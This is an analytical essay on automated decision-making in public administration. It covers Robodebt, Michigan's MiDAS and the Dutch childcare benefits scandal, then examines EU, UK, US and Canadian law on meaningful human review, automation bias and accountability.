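Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The agency running it removed officials from most cases. After a change of government, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

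The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Under the old procedure, compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Robodebt replaced most of this work:

| Step | Who or what carried it out | Who could have caught an error |
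|---|---|---|
| Compare tax records with declared income | Software | An officer, under the old procedure |
| Ask the recipient to explain the difference | Automatic letter | The recipient, if the letter arrived |
| Spread the employer's figure evenly over the period | Software, unless the recipient supplied details that explained the difference | Nobody |
| Raise a debt, with a possible 10% penalty | Software | The recipient, by asking for a review |
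| Recover the money from benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts | The department, sometimes through debt collectors | A tribunal or court, if the recipient appealed |

The central error was in the third step. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but employers often reported a total for the whole year. The scheme divided that total by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, as Information Age explains.

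Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Correct calculation | Calculation with averaged income |
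|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$350 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$200 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| Debt with 10% penalty | A$0 | A$2,860 |

The tax record and her declaration are both accurate. She appears to owe money only because the software has moved half her wages into months when she was out of work.

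Deanna Amato, whose test case helped to end the scheme, had a debt of about this size. InnovationAus reports that the department sent its letters about the A$2,754 debt to an old address, and that she learned of it only when the government took her entire A$1,709 tax refund. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded in November 2019 that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure were all unlawful. Information Age reports that the court found the decision-maker had no material that could support the debt, so its conclusion was "irrational" in the legal sense.

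### A veto in the hands of the recipient

Robodebt's debt decisions were at level four or five for officials, but they worked like level three for recipients, because a debt took effect unless the recipient produced evidence to stop it.

Most recipients were in a poor position to do so. The debts could go back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The letters omitted the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that the department could have expected most recipients to end up with averaged debts by default.

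Some people did respond, logging in and confirming the annual total because it was correct, but the system still averaged it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts calculated by averaging.

Status quo bias may explain why some people did not reply, but many never received the letter, did not understand it or could not get the documents. The scheme treated all these cases as if they were evidence of undeclared income. Under the old procedure, an unanswered letter would have meant more work for an officer. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the acting Ombudsman's finding that the scheme shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual.

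The scale made individual checking still less likely. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. The last part of an earlier limited release had involved only about 1,000 people, and nobody had properly evaluated the pilots. Compliance officers also struggled with the new system. The software deleted income details and counted some earnings twice, so poor design is enough to explain their difficulties without the out-of-the-loop problem.

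### Five years of warnings

People inside and outside government identified the error repeatedly:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | News reports described wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister | The department paused the system to fix operational problems, while ministers defended it |
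| By May 2017 | About 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department followed the tribunal's directions in individual cases and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

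Murphy (2021) gives the count of tribunal decisions in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a first settlement with recipients. These decisions should have been the most useful warnings, because independent people had examined real cases and found the general fault. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later applicants could not easily benefit from earlier wins. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant rulings of this kind and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

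The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation could also have stopped the scheme. *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017) criticised the scheme's usability, transparency and testing. But the full report accepted that the debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The Ombudsman had relied partly on false assurances. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled colleagues helping to prepare the proposal to cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman's mistake was therefore closer to misplaced trust in officials than to automation bias.

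### What explains Robodebt

The software did what its designers intended. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described the automation as a rigid system of business rules. The system was highly automated but had almost no technical autonomy, so anyone who knew that casual workers' earnings vary from week to week could have found the fault without understanding a complicated model.

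In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases, but they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. An official who applied the averaging rule by hand would have produced the same false debt as the software. The rule itself was unlawful, and automation made it possible to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people.

Institutional pressure helps explain why the averaging rule stayed in place. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Abandoning averaging would have meant losing much of those savings. Automation bias may have made some managers too confident in the data, but it cannot explain why officials left legal advice unfinished or concealed it.

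How much senior officials knew remains partly unresolved. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which led recipients to claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that an official knew of the unlawfulness or was recklessly indifferent to it. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement that covers the misfeasance claim, so no court tried the claim.

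The government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has since refunded or cancelled these debts. The new settlement provides up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from the first. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of the new settlement.

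### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS that not only asserted debts but also decided that people had committed fraud, which requires a judgement about what they intended.

A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and information from employers. One method, "income spreading", divided a person's earnings in a three-month quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who worked in January and truthfully reported no income in March could therefore appear to have lied.

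The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. It often went to an online account the claimant no longer used, and the claimant had ten days to reply. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. As in Robodebt, the person with the strongest reason to correct the error might not know about it until the state had taken the money.

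The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Charette (2018), in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results:

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row shows that having a person in the process does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Nearly 10,000 people received a wrong fraud finding even though a member of staff had some involvement in the case. This is the best evidence from the three scandals that automation bias may have contributed, but it is not proof. "Some involvement" could mean anything from investigating the case to completing one step in it, and the figures do not show whether staff had access to contradicting evidence.

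The difference between 85% and 44% does not measure the benefit of human review either. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the cases that reached them may have had stronger evidence of fraud.

The design of the procedure explains the fully automated findings better than any official's bias does. The agency allowed the software to treat an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding, although failing to answer is little evidence of intent. Claimants challenged the system in federal court in 2015, and the agency ended fully automated fraud findings that August. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the alleged violation of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

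### Where the Dutch scandal belongs

Sources disagree about how automated the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were. Van Rooy places them at level five with Robodebt, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the tax authority's algorithm a decisional aid. The disagreement matters because automation bias could have affected individual cases only if officials took part in deciding them.

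The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a self-learning model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores and could ask the parents for evidence of their costs, but received no explanation of why the model had selected them.

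Officials decided to withdraw the allowance, so the decision itself was not level five. "Decision aid" is closer, but it suggests advice about what to decide, and the model mainly determined whom officials would examine. In terms of stages, the authority automated the selection of cases and left the choice of action to people. Van Rooy's label fits only the selection, which took effect without an official approving each choice.

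The outcome was severe largely because the authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €8,000 but could not document the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all €8,000. Even an official who checked her file carefully and recognised that she was honest could have reached that result.

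Some families came under suspicion without any risk score. The authority's fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. The Dutch National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) examined one such investigation, which affected 232 families, and found their treatment disproportionately harsh. In 2017, a lawyer at the authority advised it to compensate these parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

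The courts might have corrected the rule, but they supported it for years, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), concluded that the authority's conduct had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents.

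Automation bias could have contributed, because an official who knew that a file had a high score, but not why, might have looked harder for missing receipts than for signs of honesty. But the fraud team's investigations led to similar injustices without the model, and the repayment rule left officials little room for leniency. The harsh policy and the pressure to pursue fraud therefore explain more of the harm than automation bias does, though the discriminatory model helps explain who was harmed.

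### When staff cannot override the result

According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), Australia now uses software to calculate aged-care packages for older people. An assessor meets the applicant and enters the information but cannot override the result.

This arrangement reverses the Dutch one. People gather the information and the software chooses the outcome. The assessor does not decide the package, so automation bias in the usual sense cannot affect that choice. The risk is that an assessor will recognise a mistake and be unable to correct it. For example, someone might be able to dress alone on the day of the assessment but need help on most other days. If the form has no place for that fact, the assessor's knowledge of it will not affect the result.

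Assessors may still influence the outcome through the data they enter. If they learn which answers lead to more support, they could exaggerate a difficulty for someone they believe the program treats unfairly. This would help some applicants but hide the program's errors, because the data would seem to justify the result. Selective sympathy could then return, and it would be harder to see in the data than in a log of overrides.

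Agencies have a reasonable argument for not letting staff override a tool. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse predictions when they departed from their tool, and a fixed calculation treats people with the same answers alike. An agency could test the argument by letting assessors record objections without changing the result, then having an independent team reassess a sample of cases with and without objections. If the objections usually proved right, the ban on overrides would be causing errors that staff could have prevented.

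### Utah's move from approval to sampling

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that reduces human involvement in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

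| Patients | Doctor's role | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Two |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Four |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Five for most patients |

The pilot skips level three, so a doctor's silence never counts as advance approval of a prescription. But after the first 100 patients, a doctor who finds a mistake may have to correct a treatment that has already begun.

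The early stages can provide only limited evidence of safety. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. Both calculations assume that doctors notice every serious error. If automation bias leads them to approve prescriptions too readily, they may report no errors even when some occurred.

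Sampling then determines how long a new fault can continue. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a software update causes a serious error in 1% of cases, and a doctor checks 50 of each week's cases at random. The sample would include at least one error in only about 40% of weeks. On average, it would take two or three weeks and about 25 wrong prescriptions before one reached the doctor, who would still have to recognise it.

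Acne is a relatively low-risk condition for trying this, because patients can see whether their skin is getting worse and the short list of treatments limits the harm from a wrong choice. A person wrongly recorded as owing a debt may not notice until the government takes their tax refund, so a benefits agency that copied Utah's schedule would have to look for errors itself, including among people who never complained.

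## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for decisions that software makes alone, so a benefits office there would change its legal position if it went from approving every decision to checking a sample, as Utah's pilot does. Whether those rules apply depends on what the human reviewer does, and lawmakers have set different standards for this.

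### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit has both kinds of effect. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

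The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A benefits office would normally need such a law. The law must contain safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. European data protection authorities add, in guidance quoted by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that whoever intervenes must have the "authority and capability to change the decision". With such a law in place, a public body can take decisions even at level five.

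The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states' governments appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the proposal (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The existing wording applies unless the proposal becomes law.

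### When a score is already a decision

An office might expect to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*, saying that its clients, such as banks, made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

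The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score affected people significantly.

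The CJEU was concerned that a narrower reading would leave people without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not taken a decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If a national agency scored benefit claimants and local offices stopped payments whenever the score was high, the agency's calculation of the score could therefore be the prohibited decision, even if an official signed off on every stop. The law is less clear when an office scores its own claimants. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection in a case with three parties, but here a claimant could ask the same office about both the score and the decision.

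It is also hard to establish how strongly an official draws on a score. The Dane County trial showed that a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to prove reliance on it, so a court would need to know what officials decide without a score.

### Article 14 and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, explicitly addresses automation bias. Its high-risk category includes many systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits or asylum. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies or bodies that develop these systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the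 article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst damage.

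None of these requirements applied at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities:

| System | Date when Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New high-risk system for uses such as benefits or asylum | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Older system of this kind whose design changes significantly after that date | From the change |
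| Older system intended for public authorities, without such a change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that introduced its software in November 2027 and did not change the design could therefore wait almost three years longer than an office that introduced its software a month later.

A duty to promote AI literacy already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures that support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

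The AI Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably does not meet it. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation, so it would probably fall outside the definition too. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. Its causes include tiredness, workload, training, accountability and interface design. A provider can redesign a screen or improve the instructions, but it cannot reduce an official's caseload.

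Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, which would make a benefits office responsible for the causes of automation bias that it controls. This reading is sensible, but the text does not state it, and an office could dispute it.

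Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider could not comply with Article 14 just by adding a warning to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. But a regulator would then have to prove that officials were unaware of the bias or that it had affected their decisions. One wrong approval would be weak evidence, since the official may have misread a date. Recreating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision.

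Experts would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and sometimes there is no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI system that shortlists job applicants. Its provider considers a shortlist fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If ten men and ten women apply and the system selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the shortlist fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. A benefits office can identify an error more easily when the dispute is about whose wages appear in a tax record.

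The duty could also encourage too much distrust. A provider worried about fines might design its software to cast doubt on its own recommendations. The office and its claimants would then be harmed when officials overturned correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including studies of algorithm aversion.

They also identify a gap in the definition of high risk. A provider can exempt some systems based on its own assessment, for example if a system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify, so the exemption should not cover software that scores claimants. A provider might still claim it for a tool that summarises files, even though a summary can influence an official as much as a score.

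Full compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR, because an official who understands automation bias can still simply follow the score.

### The UK's safeguards for automated decisions

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most such decisions are now lawful if the organisation provides the safeguards in the new Article 22C. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Erskine-Fox notes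 in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive.

Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as medical records. An office that used medical records to stop disability benefits automatically would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

The ICO set out what it considers meaningful human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the relevant data, understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome. They should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either, so the clerks who entered Dutch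 students' grant applications in 1986 would not have met this test.

Applied to the five levels of automation, the draft guidance would work roughly as follows:

| Level | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|
| 1. Offers options | No, if the official considers the case before choosing |
| 2. Acts on approval | Yes, if the official approves without assessing the case |
| 3. Acts unless vetoed | Yes, unless the official assesses the case before the deadline |
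| 4. Acts, then informs | Yes, because any review comes too late |
| 5. Acts alone | Yes |

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an unused veto would be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. The police rules use the same test of meaningful involvement as the general rules and took full effect on the same day, according to the official text in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). But a police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if someone meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

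The draft guidance may also leave out some simple software. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An office could argue that a program does the same when it stops payments to everyone who earns above a threshold. The ICO might reject that argument, since it gives automated benefit assessments as an example of decisions the rules cover, but its example involves profiling.

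These standards could still change. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations have implemented meaningful involvement inconsistently.

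### The duty to inquire

If an official is meaningfully involved, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, but an older principle of English public law may still protect the person affected. In a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over school reorganisation, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Courts have since applied this duty to other public decision-makers.

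The Tameside duty arguably extends to decisions made with AI advice, because it concerns what the official found out, whatever the level of automation. If an official refused asylum because an AI summary left out the applicant's explanation for conflicting dates, the reasonable steps the duty requires might have included reading that part of the interview transcript.

The duty is limited, however, because a public body has considerable freedom to decide how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Courts also accept that ministers often rely on summaries written by their staff. An applicant would probably have to show that the summary omitted something the official was legally bound to consider, or that the department had good reason to distrust it. The second argument would be stronger against the Home Office than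 against most departments, because its own specialists found faulty summaries in its pilot.

### The United States and Canada

The main US federal policy is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and an opportunity to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

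Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security uses this definition to avoid the safeguards. Froude writes that the department classed several tools as not high-impact because staff did not fully rely on the tools' output, although the memorandum presumes that these tools are high-impact.

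One of the department's systems uses surveillance towers to detect people near the border and alert agents. The department says that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude's argument is persuasive, because an agent can check whether an alert was correct but will not learn about people the system did not flag. The towers resemble the Dutch childcare model, which selected the families that officials investigated. The phrase "a principal basis" also supports Froude, because it allows a human judgement to be another principal basis.

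Froude's broader argument is less convincing. Froude claims that nobody can review an AI's output independently, because people cannot forget what they have seen. The output probably has some influence on the reviewer, but that does not make it a principal basis for the decision. In Dane County, for example, the advice had only a small effect on the judge's decisions.

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions bases its requirements for human involvement on the harm a system could cause. Agencies complete a questionnaire that assigns each system an impact level from one (minor, brief effects) to four (severe, irreversible effects). These impact levels are separate from the five levels of automation. Software can decide without direct human involvement at impact levels one and two, but a person must make the final decision at levels three and four. The directive also covers software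 that only assists officials, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

The result depends heavily on how an agency rates the harm. Wrongly stopping a benefit may look reversible if the office can repay the money, but the claimant may have lost their home by then.

### Two hundred approvals in a day

Suppose an official in the benefits office approves 200 recommendations to stop payments in a working day of seven and a half hours. This leaves an average of two and a quarter minutes per case, including the time it takes to open a file. The computer logs show that the official opened ten files and approved the other 190 recommendations without looking at any evidence. If the office were subject to each set of rules in turn, the results would probably be:

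| Rule | 190 unopened files | Ten files the official assessed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless a law with safeguards authorises the decisions | Allowed, unless the score itself counts as the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22C | Solely automated, but generally lawful with the safeguards | Human decisions, so the safeguards do not apply |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable at the end of 2026 | Not yet applicable at the end of 2026 |
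| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact, because the recommendation is a principal basis | Still high-impact if the recommendation remains a principal basis |
| Canada's directive | At impact levels three and four, a person must decide, and a bare approval is doubtful | Satisfies the requirement for a human decision |

Without the logs, the speed would be suspicious but not conclusive. Two minutes may be enough to compare a name and date of birth, but far too little to work out a year's earnings. In 2019 the ICO said that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In its 2026 draft, the ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved. An office that kept only a list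 of 200 approvals would struggle to show that they were human decisions.

The European and British tests apply whether or not the approvals were correct. All 190 stops could be justified and still count as solely automated, because the official did not assess them. In this respect the tests are better at detecting complacency than automation bias. A review might well count as meaningful if the official opened the file, read the employer's letter and deferred to the software anyway, or if the official worked through every payslip but was anchored.

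The UK rules also give the office a reason to exaggerate the official's role, because it must provide the Article 22C safeguards if it admits that the 190 approvals were automatic. If it successfully presents them as human decisions, those claimants have only the ordinary procedures for challenging a benefit decision.

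## Whether a human reviewer makes a decision accountable

Legal tests of human review check whether a person took a real part in a decision. Policymakers also want a person involved so that somebody can answer for the decision if it is wrong. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, in which the system assists, a person reviews the output, and accountability supposedly remains intact.

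The most widely accepted definition of accountability in public administration comes from Bovens. As Jameson (2025) summarises it, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum that has the authority to say no. For a benefits office, the forum might be a tribunal, an ombudsman or parliament.

### Four premises

The argument for relying on a human reviewer has four premises:

1. The official has the authority to depart from the software's advice.
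2. The official can tell when the advice is wrong.
3. The official will act on that knowledge.
4. Somebody can call the official to account for the result.

The conclusion is that the public body remains accountable for decisions it makes with the software.

Most of the 41 policy documents that Green surveyed depend on some version of this argument. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green argues that any nominal human involvement satisfies their wording, though regulators read some of them more strictly. Another 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and ten of those concern risk tools in American courts and child protection. The other seven require "meaningful" human input. Under these, reviewers should be able to disagree with the tool, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but Green found that none of the seven precisely defines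 "meaningful".

Authority to overrule software prevents few errors on its own if officials often miss the software's mistakes or accept recommendations they know are wrong. Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly recommends stopping 100 payments. Officials notice 50 of the mistakes and reject 40 of those recommendations. The other 60 payments are wrongly stopped, even though the officials had full authority to prevent this.

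Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an official can answer for individual decisions. The public body chose the software and set the caseload, and a tribunal examining a single stop might never ask about either.

### Authority and real choices

Officials usually have the authority to depart from advice, but they may have too few options for that authority to matter. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting people's options affects their sense of responsibility, using the same kind of drone task as *Give Me a Choice*. The 274 participants watched a delivery drone run into ten critical situations and had a few seconds to choose a response to each. An AI left them with six, four, two or only one action they could select.

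People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with more. Cutting the choice from six actions to two made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so people with several options may have felt responsible for something they could not have prevented, though they may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. An official with only "approve" and "reject" buttons might likewise feel fully responsible when the right response, asking for payslips, is not available.

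This premise is the easiest to make true, because an agency can add the missing options and allow time to use them.

### Noticing errors and acting on them

Green's first criticism of oversight policies is that most research suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than predicting. Explanations of how the tool works may not help. In experiments Green cites, they led people to trust wrong advice more.

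However, a reviewer can catch a tool's errors without predicting better than it on average, if they have information it lacks in the cases where it is wrong. The Allegheny County screeners seem to have had such information, as did the one in ten judges who improved on the tool in Angelova and colleagues' study. The premise that reviewers can catch errors is therefore true of some officials and some errors, and an agency has to find out which ones.

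Officials who notice an error may still let it through to protect themselves. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions relies on this motive, but the decisions do not show whether the public blames judges less for following advice.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with 2,765 Americans. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

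Participants blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Rejecting its advice raised blame by about 6%, and the source of the advice made no significant difference. In a second study, with 1,423 people, none of these differences was significant. Some evidence suggested that people saw agreeing with the algorithm as a failure to use one's own judgement.

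Officials may therefore be following advice to protect themselves from blame, even though the public does not blame them less for doing so. But an official may care more about blame from a supervisor or a hostile newspaper than from the average survey participant. In the second study, people with the most trust in experts placed about 33% more blame on a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice than people with the least trust did. The scenario also covered only mistaken leniency, so it does not show how people would judge an official who wrongly stopped a payment on the software's advice.

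### The moral crumple zone

The official who approved a decision is usually easy to identify but may not be the person who most deserves the blame, which is a difficulty for the fourth premise. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

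One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A filter problem set off the accident, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with that filter. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error". The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information in a control room that others had designed.

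Rules can create a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met the standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. A benefits office would do the same if it approved software on condition that an official checks every decision to stop someone's benefits. Any wrongful stop would then count as the official's error, even if the official had ten seconds per case.

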